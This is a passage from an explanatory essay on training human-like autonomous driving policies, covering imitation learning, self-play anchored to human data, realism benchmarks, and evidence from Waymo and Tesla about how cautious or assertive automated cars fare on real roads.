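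Christiano proposes going back to maximising something. The robot could infer the person's goal and pursue it, or a rater could score how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behaviour, and the robot could maximise that score. In both cases, stacking slowly should beat failing. But the first option depends on inferring goals from behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be impossible without assumptions about how people plan. Christiano calls maximisation a sensible response, but he would also like to avoid some of its possible problems, so he thinks repairing direct imitation is worth trying.

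### Why these failures are hard to anticipate

In familiar situations, a clone may behave so much like a person that people around it come to expect human behaviour in unfamiliar ones too. If a human driver skids, the driver behind can guess that the skidding driver will try to slow down and steer back into the lane. A clone trained without examples of skids may do neither, and knowing how people drive doesn't help predict what it will do instead.

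Experience with one clone may not help predict another's mistakes. Codevilla and colleagues trained two clones on the same recordings, changing only the random seed. One ran into other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop even when there was no danger.

Tests on recordings can miss these failures, as they did with the car in Grand Theft Auto V, so engineers have to let the policy act and watch what happens. Even then, an average can hide the problem. Suppose that at one moment in 1,000, a clone does something to which observers gave a probability of 1 in 10,000. The natural log of that probability is −9.2, so these moments lower the clone's average predictability score by less than 0.01. That change would be easy to overlook, even if one of those actions could cause a crash with a lorry crossing the intersection.

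## How are human-like driving policies trained, and how well do they drive?

A policy cloned from recorded driving can fail once it drifts into situations unlike those in the recordings, and a policy trained by pure self-play may settle on habits that no human driver shares. Researchers have tried three main ways to address these problems. Some start with imitation and use rewards to correct its failures. Others use no human driving data and design the reward to encourage good driving. A third group trains by self-play but pulls the policy toward a human anchor, a policy cloned from human data.

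### Repairing an imitator with rewards

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, recorded by Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis. They trained a policy to maximise

expected reward + λ E[ln π(a | s)],

where the second term is the behavioural cloning score. The reward only penalised coming within a metre of another vehicle or of the road's edge. Everything else about driving naturally had to come from the recordings.

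A classifier trained to predict collisions and near misses identified the difficult scenes. In the hardest 1% of scenes, the combined policy collided or left the road 38% less often than pure imitation and 40% less often than reinforcement learning alone. The policy trained by reinforcement learning alone also swerved more and accelerated more abruptly. The two penalties didn't specify smooth driving, so the combined policy had learned it from the recordings.

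All the other road users in these tests repeated their recorded movements, whatever the car did. The policy therefore never practised with drivers who respond to it, and such practice is the main thing self-play adds.

### Writing good driving into the reward

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving without human examples. Training took less than ten days in the paper's simulator, GIGAFLOW, on one machine with eight graphics processors.

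The reward has nine terms. Agents earn points for reaching waypoints, making progress and driving along the centre of a lane in the right direction. They lose points for collisions, leaving the road, harsh movements, reversing, crossing a stop line at a red light and taking too long. The weights of most terms vary at random between agents, so some drive cautiously while others are likely to run red lights. Up to 5% of agents sometimes can't see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake for no reason. As with the varied partners in Overcooked, training with these drivers teaches the policy not to rely on others behaving as it does.

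GIGAFLOW also shows that an agent can learn one human convention, which side of the road to drive on, without watching people. The agents observe each lane's direction, the reward favours following it, and some of the training maps are mirror images of others. After this training, the policy could drive in test scenes from American cities and from Singapore, where traffic keeps left. This works because a map records which way traffic flows, though not other conventions such as how long drivers wait before taking their turn at a junction.

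The GIGAFLOW policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks. On one of them, Waymax, which uses scenes recorded by Waymo, it collided in 0.43% of scenes, compared with 4.59% for a behavioural clone. However, the clone stayed closer to the recorded driver's position, at an average distance of 2.26 metres compared with 5.87 for the GIGAFLOW policy. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed the GIGAFLOW policy's 187 collisions and judged that it had caused, and could have avoided, only five. Most of the others began with vehicles already overlapping or came from strange behaviour by the benchmark's simulated drivers.

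The policy drove more than 3 million km between incidents in traffic made up of careful copies of itself, while American drivers travel about 829,000 km per crash reported to the police. This doesn't show that the policy is safer than people, because it drove only among copies of itself and didn't have to recognise anything through a camera.

Hand-built rewards also need a lot of care. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues kept red lights to ten seconds or less during training. Their agents value a reward less the later it comes, so a longer wait could have made running the light worthwhile. Sisask and colleagues trained their own policies in a similar way and examined 110 red-light violations. About 84% seemed to come from a difference between the training rule and the test's rule. In the other 16%, the car avoided the penalty for crossing the stop line by going around it through the oncoming lane,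 which the line didn't cover.

Their policy also stopped for only 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk, because the reward gave it no incentive to stop for them. A penalty for driving past them could fix this. But Sisask and colleagues haven't found a general rule for deciding whether a car yielded properly at a stop line, and they suggest learning such behaviour from human data.

Some methods still use no human data. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together by self-play, with separate rewards for each, without using recorded movements or anchoring the policies to human behaviour.

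### From Diplomacy to driving

The idea of a human anchor came to driving from the game Diplomacy, where researchers penalised self-play agents for deviating from a policy that imitated human players, during both learning and move search. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, this produced agents that coordinated better with people.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, applied the same idea to traffic. They used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning method that improves a policy in small steps, and called their version Human-Regularized PPO. It minimises

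(1 − λ) · PPO loss + λ · KL(anchor ‖ policy).

The anchor was a policy cloned from only 30 minutes of driving. The only reward was one point for reaching the destination, and a car that crashed or left the road was removed from the scene. Cornelisse and Vinitsky then tested the anchored policy on one car at a time in 10,000 new scenes, where the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. The anchored policy collided in 14.65% of cases, compared with 27.30% for plain self-play. The clone collided about as often as the anchored policy, but it reached its destination only 44% of the time, compared with 76% for the anchored policy.

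The anchored policy also didn't reproduce many of the bad actions in its data. When the researchers replayed the recorded drivers' actions in the simulator, the cars left the road more than 12% of the time. The anchored policy did so only 2% to 4% of the time. Most of the replay errors probably weren't the drivers' own, because the researchers had to infer steering and acceleration from the cars' positions and then round the results to a fairly coarse grid. With a finer method, Cornelisse and colleagues later reduced the off-road rate in replay to 1.2% on a similar set of recordings.

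A year later, *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much stronger anchor, a large imitation model trained on Waymo's full public dataset. The anchor received the whole scene as input, while each self-play car received only its surroundings. *SPACER* tried two ways of using the anchor, either giving the car a bonus of ln anchor(a) for taking action a or subtracting a penalty proportional to KL(policy ‖ anchor).

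The bonus alone favours the most probable human action, much like a majority vote, so the cars' behaviour became less varied and hardly more realistic. The penalty also rewards variety, as expanding it shows:

−KL(policy ‖ anchor) = E[ln anchor(a)] − E[ln policy(a)],

where both averages are over the policy's own actions. The first term is the bonus, and the second is larger when the policy spreads its choices out. In the tests, the penalty accounted for most of the improvement. The anchor's quality mattered surprisingly little, and even the weakest one produced a policy that scored well above the anchor itself on realism. The finished policies were about 50 times smaller than the imitation model and ran about ten times faster, which is useful for simulating large amounts of traffic.

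### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues asked how much human data an anchor needs. They train their policy in two stages. In the first, they clone an anchor τ from recordings of the Waymo car in each scene, with an expert driver at the wheel. The researchers then freeze the anchor. In the second stage, they train a new policy π from scratch by self-play, minimising

L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ E[KL(τ(· | o) ‖ π(· | o))],

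where o is what a car observes, θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and λ is 0.075. Averaging over the situations that the self-play cars reach lets the anchor guide them even where no recorded driver went. The reward is +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. The second stage covers about 63 years of simulated driving, but the whole process takes only 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

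The policy was compared with plain self-play and with SMART, a leading imitation model, in 10,000 new scenes. In most tests, the policy being tested controlled one car while everyone else repeated their recorded movements. The car was counted as at fault in a collision if it drove into a vehicle in front of it. The last column of the table shows the results when copies of the same policy controlled everyone.

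| Policy | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Collisions among copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% | 9.5% |
| Imitator | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| Plain self-play | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
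| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.0% |

With 30 minutes of human driving data, the anchored policy caused a third as many collisions as plain self-play and fewer than half as many as an imitator trained on 2,500 times as much data. Giving the anchored policy more than 30 minutes of data made little difference to the rate of collisions it caused.

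The 30-minute figure slightly understates how much human data the method uses, because the self-play cars also trained in up to 50,000 scenes whose roads, starting positions and destinations came from real traffic. With only ten such scenes and the same 30 minutes of human driving, the at-fault rate was 14%. The policy needs this scene data, although maps and starting positions are much easier to collect than good driving.

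The improvement also looks smaller on the other measures. The anchored policy left the road more often than plain self-play and was in more collisions that weren't its fault (1.3% compared with 0.6%). As a result, the two policies reached their destinations without colliding or leaving the road almost equally often, in 96.8% and 96.7% of scenes. The extra collisions may have happened partly because recorded cars can't brake. If a car waits where the original driver didn't, a recorded car may hit it from behind, although a real driver would probably have stopped.

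The anchored policy's collisions were also less serious. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated how much each at-fault collision would change the car's speed, which is a good predictor of injury. The change exceeded 15 mph in 23.3% of collisions for plain self-play and 2.0% for the anchored policy. The 2.0% represents only about one collision, so the true share is uncertain. But the anchored policy's largest speed change was also half that of plain self-play, at 7.4 metres per second compared with 14.8.

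### Did the policy learn conventions or just slow down?

Plain self-play cars finished their trips in 3.8 seconds on average, while anchored cars took 6.4. The plain self-play cars hurry because training multiplies the reward for arriving by 0.99 for every tenth of a second the trip takes. Arriving after 3.8 seconds is therefore worth 0.68 points, but after 6.4 seconds only 0.53. People want to arrive on time but don't usually try to arrive as early as possible, and anchoring makes the cars somewhat more patient too.

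Driving more slowly would make collisions rarer and gentler even if the policy had learned nothing about how people take turns. There is some evidence that it learned more than to slow down. In the researchers' videos, anchored cars keep larger gaps, avoid cutting in and yield at intersections. They also follow the recorded drivers' paths more closely, with an average sideways error of 1.3 metres instead of 2.4, though some of this may come from slowing down, since the fast cars often had to swerve around others. Testing a plain self-play policy that drives at human speed would help to separate the effect of speed from that of learning how people drive.

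The test with recorded drivers can't settle this either. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained cars directly against recordings, the cars caused even fewer collisions with recorded drivers than the anchored policy did (0.2% to 0.3%). But among copies of themselves, their at-fault rate rose to between 0.8% and 1.2%. A policy can evidently do well in this test by learning to avoid traffic that never reacts. With real drivers, it would also have to deal with people trying to predict what it will do.

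The researchers also tested the policies in 200 scenes where the Waymo car's path crossed many others. The at-fault rate of the policies with at least 30 minutes of human data rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%, while plain self-play did worse, at 4.9%. The imitator trained on 52 days of data had a rate of 2.7%, so in difficult traffic a small anchor worked about as well as a large imitation model. The researchers write that the anchored policies kept their lead over the imitator, but these results no longer show a clear lead.

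### The most realistic policy isn't the safest

Researchers often measure human-likeness with the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. A policy receives about one second of recorded traffic and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. The realism score measures how probable the recorded outcome is under those simulations. It combines nine features, including speed, acceleration, distance to other road users, collisions and leaving the road.

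On the 2023 version of the scale, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that a policy in which nobody ever moves scored 0.50, the GIGAFLOW policy scored 0.62, and the recorded drivers themselves scored only 0.72. A gap of a few hundredths can therefore be meaningful. Scores from different papers are harder to compare, since even plain self-play gets 0.680 in one and 0.710 in another.

Cornelisse and colleagues measured both realism and collisions:

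| Policy | Realism | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 0.680 | 2.1% |
| Self-play anchored to 30 minutes of driving | 0.725 | 0.7% |
| Imitator trained on 52 days of driving | 0.755 | 1.6% |

The anchor improved both, but the imitator was still the most realistic. It also caused more than twice as many collisions as the anchored policy. Similarly, Chang and colleagues' best imitator scored 0.766 for realism and their anchored policy 0.741, but the anchored policy collided and left the road less often.

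This can happen because a policy may match people's speeds and distances nearly all the time and still make a rare, serious mistake. A policy can even get a better collision score by crashing where sensor noise makes two recorded cars appear to overlap. Chang and colleagues also describe a simulated car that drove straight on where the recorded car had turned into a parking lot. It stayed on the road but got a low score for its use of the map because it hadn't done what the recorded driver did.

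How much realism matters depends on what the policy is for. To test a self-driving car in simulation, engineers need traffic that makes human mistakes about as often as people do, because simulated drivers that never made them would make the test too easy. For a policy that will drive a real car, measuring realism is useful mainly for spotting strange habits the policy may have developed, and it can't replace counting crashes.

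### What the anchor keeps

A small calculation shows which human habits an anchored policy should copy. Suppose a car makes a single choice, each action a earns a reward r(a), and training maximises

E[r(a)] − λ KL(policy ‖ anchor).

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another can't improve the total. This means that r(a) − λ ln[policy(a) / anchor(a)] has to be the same for every action, which gives

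policy(a) ∝ anchor(a) · exp(r(a)/λ).

The policy starts with the probability that a person would take each action and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the action's reward. If two actions have the same reward, the policy chooses between them in the same proportion as people do.

The table applies this to three habits. The frequencies and rewards are made up, and each reward is relative to doing the alternative.

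| Behaviour | How often people do it | Extra reward | How often the policy does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the right | 99.9% | 0 | 99.9% |
| Pulling out too early at a junction | 30% | −5λ | 0.3% |
| Stopping fully at an empty stop sign | 0.5% | −λ, for the lost time | 0.2% |
| The same, with a reward for stopping | 0.5% | 9.9λ | 99% |

The policy drives on the same side of the road as people do, because neither side by itself gives a higher reward. It drops most of the dangerous mistakes, because they lead to crashes, which lower the reward. But it keeps the rolling stop, and stops slightly less often than people do, because stopping takes time and doesn't raise the reward.

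People stop 0.5% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 199. To make the car stop 99% of the time, or odds of 99 to 1, the reward has to multiply the human odds by 99 × 199 = 19,701. Stopping therefore needs a reward advantage of λ ln 19,701, or about 9.9λ, to overcome the anchor. If people stopped 15% of the time, an advantage of about 6.3λ would be enough.

This is only an illustration. It uses the direction of the KL divergence that Chang and colleagues use, while Cornelisse and colleagues use KL(anchor ‖ policy). With that direction, if people stop with probability s, getting the policy to stop with probability q requires an advantage of

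λ [(1 − s)/(1 − q) − s/q].

For s = 0.5%, it takes about 2λ to make the car stop half the time, compared with 5.3λ for the divergence in the other direction. But it takes 99.5λ to make it stop 99% of the time, because this divergence heavily penalises a policy for leaving out something people usually do. Real training applies the penalty ten times a second, and a full stop involves many separate actions, so these numbers can't be used to choose λ in practice.

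*TerraZero* (2026), which trains driving policies without demonstrations, argues that Human-Regularized PPO ties cars to the recorded behaviour and keeps self-play from exploring freely beyond it. This can be strictly true with KL(policy ‖ anchor), because an action to which the anchor gives no probability stays at zero whatever its reward. But Human-Regularized PPO uses KL(anchor ‖ policy), which allows new actions as long as the policy keeps some probability on the usual human ones. It is therefore better at adding behaviour than at removing a common habit.

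On its own, the 30-minute anchor of Cornelisse and colleagues reached its destination safely in 37% of scenes with recorded traffic, while the policy trained with it did so in 97%. Self-play removed most of the failures that the reward penalised and kept the anchor's calmer pace, which the reward didn't include. Expert drivers rarely crash or leave the road, so the anchor's failures came mostly from the cloning. The results are therefore good evidence that a policy can learn to drive well from a poor copy of good drivers, but much weaker evidence that it can do so from a copy of bad drivers.

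### A red light that doesn't count

Most of these tests can't detect customary violations. In Cornelisse and colleagues' simulator, the cars can see lanes, road lines, road edges and other road users, but not traffic lights or stop signs. A car that runs a red light counts as a complete success if it reaches its destination without hitting anyone. None of the nine features in the 2023 realism score concerns traffic law, so a policy can lose points for running a light only if its speed or position differs from the recorded driver's.

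Benchmarks that do represent traffic lights differ in how heavily they penalize running a red light. CARLA penalizes it nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that nuPlan, the benchmark with the scenes from Singapore, doesn't penalize it at all, and that running a red light can even raise the score because the car makes more progress and avoids braking hard.

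The anchor was cloned from Waymo's expert drivers, who knew they were working and probably stop at more stop signs than the public does. An anchor cloned from ordinary drivers could have more of the habits that other people on the road expect, but also more traffic violations. A low collision rate wouldn't show whether the policy had copied those violations.

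## What happens when automated cars on real roads drive more or less like people?

By 2015, Google's self-driving cars had been in 16 minor accidents, and in 12 of them a human driver had hit the Google car from behind. Fortune suggested that the cars' excessive caution might be a reason. They stopped completely at stop signs, braked for even minor threats and never crossed a double yellow line, and drivers behind them may not have expected this. Chris Urmson, who led the project, called the prototypes "a little more cautious than they need to be". Google planned to make them drive more like people by having them cut corners, pause less often and creep forward at stop signs to show other drivers where they were about to go.

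### Do drivers run into cautious cars more often?

The figure of 12 in 16 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a car that never ran into anything would only have accidents in which someone else ran into it, whether or not its driving surprised anyone. To find out whether caution causes rear-end crashes, researchers need to compare how often automated and ordinary cars are hit from behind per mile.

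Differences in reporting make this comparison difficult. Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report accidents with any property damage. People usually have to report a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 in damage, and often don't even then. A gentle bump at a traffic light would therefore appear in Google's record but probably not in an ordinary driver's. Some drivers also hit the car ahead because they are looking at a phone, and would do so however that car drove.

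In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with the reporting problem by reading crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. For each of 736 crashes, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%. Of the 262 rear-end crashes, they considered 209 too minor to report.

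Waymo was the only company that published its mileage, so the researchers could calculate crash rates only for its cars. In about 50 million miles without a human driver, these cars had 64 crashes serious enough to count. The researchers compared this with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, excluding freeways because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them at the time. The table shows how many crashes Waymo's cars would have had at the human rate. The two rows on rear-end crashes cover only two-vehicle crashes.

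| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Actual number | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 203 | 64 | 32% (25–40%) |
| Waymo's car ran into the vehicle ahead | 22 | 2 | 9% (2–37%) |
| The vehicle behind ran into Waymo's car | 22 | 13 | 60% (35–103%) |
| Side or angled collision | 59 | 23 | 39% (26–59%) |

Waymo's car was in front in 13 of the 15 rear-end crashes (87%). For human drivers the share is always 50%, because every such crash has one car in front and one behind. Other drivers ran into Waymo's cars less often per mile than they ran into one another, so Waymo's share is high because its cars rarely ran into anyone else.

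The confidence interval for these crashes just includes 100% of the human rate, so the true rate could be about the same as for human drivers, but it is unlikely to be much higher. Caution might still cause some of the crashes. The reduction is smaller than for the other types, but that would be true of any careful car, because a car has less control over the driver behind it than over its own brakes. People may also leave extra room behind a vehicle that is obviously a robotaxi.

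Across all companies, the researchers counted 53 rear-end crashes that people would or might have reported. The automated car ran into the other vehicle in only three of these, but the researchers judged that it was or may have been the main contributor in seven. So in at least four crashes, the automated car may have been mainly responsible even though the other vehicle ran into it. The researchers don't say what those cars did, but sudden or unnecessary braking is an obvious possibility.

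### Waymo's cars become more assertive

For years, Waymo's cars were known for their caution. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, recalls that if another driver reached a stop sign at the same time as a Waymo, the Waymo would wait. In 2025, people in San Francisco noticed a change. One driver saw two of the cars weave through a tunnel where she had never seen anyone change lanes. At a four-way stop, a Waymo pulled out with the car beside it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. Another Waymo startled a pedestrian when it began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it.

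Waymo had deliberately made the cars more assertive. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at the company, told Bindley that it wanted them to be "confidently assertive". He said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that Waymo couldn't have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change. David Margines, another product manager, argued that assertive cars are also easier to predict. According to SFist, he said that an assertive driver blends in and does things "that you expect other humans on the road to do". He also said company data showed that the more human behaviour had made the cars safer, but SFist had not seen the data.

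His argument about predictability assumes that people expect a Waymo to drive like a person. Someone who has never encountered one may expect that, but San Franciscans had spent years getting used to cautious Waymos. The startled pedestrian concluded that Waymo had changed the programming, and the same move from a human driver might have surprised him less. Making a familiar machine more human-like can therefore make it less predictable, at least until people adjust to the new style.

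Some of the new behaviour broke traffic rules. In September 2025, two police officers in San Bruno were discussing how Waymos had started to drive more like humans when a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They pulled it over but couldn't issue a ticket, because California law didn't yet allow the police to cite a car without a driver. SFist also reports that the cars start rolling at a crosswalk when a pedestrian has nearly cleared the road, as impatient drivers do, which is technically against the rules.

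The evidence for rolling stops is much weaker. Bindley heard of one from a resident who had heard about it from a friend, and Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully.

Ludwick wouldn't discuss particular incidents, but he pointed out that traffic rules can conflict. Drivers shouldn't cross a double yellow line or obstruct traffic, but when a delivery truck blocks the lane, a person will usually cross the line to get past it. Waymo's cars now do this too. Fortune reported in 2015 that Google's cars would already edge over the line to get around parked cars and slow mail trucks. Neither Ludwick nor Margines explained how engineers produced the newer behaviour, so it's unclear whether imitation learning played any part.

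Some driving that looked assertive was, by Waymo's account, a mistaken attempt to give way. From September 2025, some Waymos stopped for a school bus but set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo explained the problem in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo's engineers had designed the cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes wrongly classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car on.

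Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions from this behaviour, and updated its cars in November 2025. But the update may not have fixed the problem. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into cars that had passed stopped school buses, and most of the violations happened after the update.

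### Do people take advantage of cars that always yield?

Bindley compares the newly assertive Waymos to a nice guy who is "tired of being taken advantage of". Before the change, Bindley says, drivers trying to get around a turning car could count on a Waymo to let them in. This suggests people knew the cars would yield, but it doesn't show how often drivers pushed in because of it. SFist mentions a cruder way to exploit the cars' caution, pranking them by putting orange traffic cones on their hoods.

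The evidence is anecdotal, but the incentive is easy to work out. Suppose a driver gains b by pushing in ahead of another car and loses c if that car doesn't yield. If it yields with probability q, pushing in pays when

q · b > (1 − q) · c, or q > c/(b + c).

If a collision would be 99 times as bad for the driver as pushing in would be good, the threshold for pushing in is a 99% chance that the other car yields. The driver will wait for people who yield 95% of the time but push in front of a car that always yields. A small difference in how reliably a car yields can therefore have a large effect on how other drivers treat it.

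People hesitate to cut in front of a human driver partly because that driver may not be paying attention. A designer wouldn't want to copy that flaw in an automated car, and more assertive driving can only partly replace its deterrent effect. A car that takes its turn promptly gives others fewer openings and may discourage drivers who aren't sure what it will do. But a driver who knows the car will brake for anyone who pulls out can still push in.

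### Did the new style make the cars safer?

Teoh and colleagues can't answer this question because their data end in December 2024, before the reports of more assertive driving. They found that the more cautious cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. Two of the same researchers had earlier found a similar reduction, 64%, for Google's cars. Even if caution sometimes surprised other drivers, these cars still had a good safety record.

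Waymo has published figures that include more recent driving. Bindley reported in December 2025 that, by the company's count, its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. Rivers, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026), gave the company's figure for serious crashes as 95% fewer. Waymo also changed other parts of its software during this time, including how the cars predict other road users, so the improvement can't be credited to the new style.

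The comparison with human drivers also depends on where the cars drive. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. If the company did more of its driving in Phoenix, its overall record could improve without any change in how the cars drive.

The comparison with people doesn't isolate the effect of driving style either. As Teoh and colleagues point out, the human rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A car that drove exactly like a sober, attentive person would also have fewer crashes than average. Injury rates are further complicated because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the study's crashes had no one inside to injure.

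Waymo could measure the effect of driving style by randomly assigning a cautious or an assertive style to cars on the same streets in the same weeks, but serious crashes are so rare that this would take a very long time. In the study, other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars about 0.26 times per million miles. By a standard approximation, Waymo would need about 850 million miles with each style (17 times the study's total) to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% reduction in these crashes. Counting minor bumps as well would cut this to perhaps a fifth. Measuring how hard the drivers behind have to brake would probably take much less time, although hard braking is only a rough guide to crash risk.

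### Do passengers want a car that drives like them?

Controlled experiments on driving style have mostly asked passengers what they like. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, asked 15 students to drive a 9.6-mile course in a simulator. In a later session, the students rode as passengers while the simulated car repeated parts of the course in four styles: the student's own, another participant's, and an aggressive and a defensive style recorded by the researchers. The researchers didn't tell the students that one of the styles was their own, and they changed the scenery and smoothed the steering to make that style harder to recognise.

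Overall, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. But on each task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, and about half were wrong about which one that was. A car that copied its owner's driving might therefore be too aggressive for them. Asking owners what style they want wouldn't necessarily help, because they might well ask for a car that drives like they do.

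The preference also depended on the situation. It was clear in only two of the four tasks, a lane change in front of a fast-approaching car and a left turn at a traffic light. In another lane-change task, several students had left so much room that the average preference was slightly more aggressive than their own driving. The experiment had 15 students, most of them under 25, and used a simulator that didn't move, so it is better evidence that people's driving and preferences can differ than of how much they differ.

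Some people do want a car that resembles them. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* reports that people who trusted self-driving cars wanted one about as aggressive as they were. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that riders felt safer when they saw the car as agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable, but it made no difference whether they saw it as extroverted.

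Researchers at the University of Warwick compared human-like and machine-like driving in real vehicles. According to *Do passengers prefer autonomous vehicles driven like humans?* (Internationales Verkehrswesen, 2019), 43 volunteers each took four rides in small automated pods around a warehouse laid out like a town centre. For half of them, the pod imitated average human driving, and for the rest it made full use of its sensors and its ability to communicate with other vehicles.

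The riders trusted the machine-like pod slightly more. After the first ride, its average trust score was 63.2, compared with 59.3 for the human-like pod. By the fourth ride, the scores had risen to 69.4 and 67.2, so getting used to either pod increased trust more than the choice of style did.

The riders disagreed most about junctions. The human-like pod always stopped and then edged forward, as if to look around the corner. The machine-like pod drove straight on if its sensors and messages from other vehicles indicated that the way was clear. Otherwise it stopped, sometimes for a vehicle its passengers couldn't yet see. Some riders found the human-like stop reassuring because it was familiar, but others wondered why a vehicle with all-round sensors needed to edge out. One rider had expected the pod to seem somewhat unnatural and was surprised that it behaved like a human driver. Like the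 people who guessed how the robot HERB would reach for a bottle, these riders based their expectations partly on what they thought the machine could do.

People outside the car may not share its passengers' preferences. Among the people Bindley interviewed, a frequent passenger liked the more assertive Waymos because they now coped with downtown traffic, while the startled pedestrian had preferred them when they followed the rules strictly. Another resident didn't want to be stuck behind a Waymo that stopped fully on an empty street, but didn't entirely trust it to judge when rolling through was safe.

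### When a car misses what other drivers understand

On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break on Interstate 280 near San Francisco, holding back traffic to clear debris from the road. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, and other drivers stay behind them. Potter describes in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* how a driverless Waymo approached the waiting traffic, edged toward an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved into the gap, and the Waymo eventually returned to its lane.

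The day before, three Waymos had driven into a closed construction area on Highway 101. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department cited both incidents and said the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped using freeways in the rest of the country too.

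Later that month, Waymo issued two recalls, which according to Rivers appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, with eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. The other concerned intersections where police officers or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which, according to Claims Journal, a Waymo had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished updating the cars for this problem by 6 November, but was still working on a fix for the closed-lane problem.

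Hogan sees these failures as signs that driving involves social interaction as well as following rules. Hogan first met a traffic break after moving to California and was confused, not having learned the convention. But the police car was swerving with its lights on, and Hogan gathered from this that the officer wanted drivers to slow down and stay behind. In the terms of Dragan and her colleagues, the car's motion was legible. A car that had only learned to copy common driving habits might not be able to make the same inference in an unfamiliar situation.

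Waymo hasn't given this as the cause. Its statement about the closed-lane recall, as reported by Claims Journal, refers only to "unusual circumstances". The company was more specific about an earlier recall for the same kind of problem, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs that closed a ramp and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to the report, the cars failed to recognise a construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. It doesn't mention imitation or a more assertive style.

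Waymo updated the software in June and returned to freeways on 25 June, but the cars were entering closed lanes again by October. The news reports on the November recalls don't say whether the causes were the same.

Human drivers also enter closed lanes and pass stopped school buses. Before the school-bus recall, Waymo's safety board reviewed how often people illegally pass school buses, but the recall report doesn't give the figures. Without comparable figures for people, nobody can tell from these incidents whether Waymo's cars make such mistakes more often. But cars running the same software are more likely to share a mistake. Five of the six cars in Phoenix entered construction zones on the same day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. Such clusters would be much less likely if each car made mistakes independently, as people do when they slip up.

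## Should an agent break a rule that most people break?

Waymo hasn't explained where its cars' more assertive habits came from, but Tesla has been more open about why its cars rolled through stop signs. In 2020 Tesla's engineers programmed them to do it, and by 2023 a trained network had learned the habit from human drivers.

### A rolling stop that engineers programmed

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises it. In October 2020 Tesla gave a small group of test users a feature called "rolling stop", which let a car go through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the car still stopped fully unless several conditions were met. The driver had to have enabled the feature, the car had to be below that speed already, and every road into the intersection needed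 a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car also needed a clear enough view and must not have detected any relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

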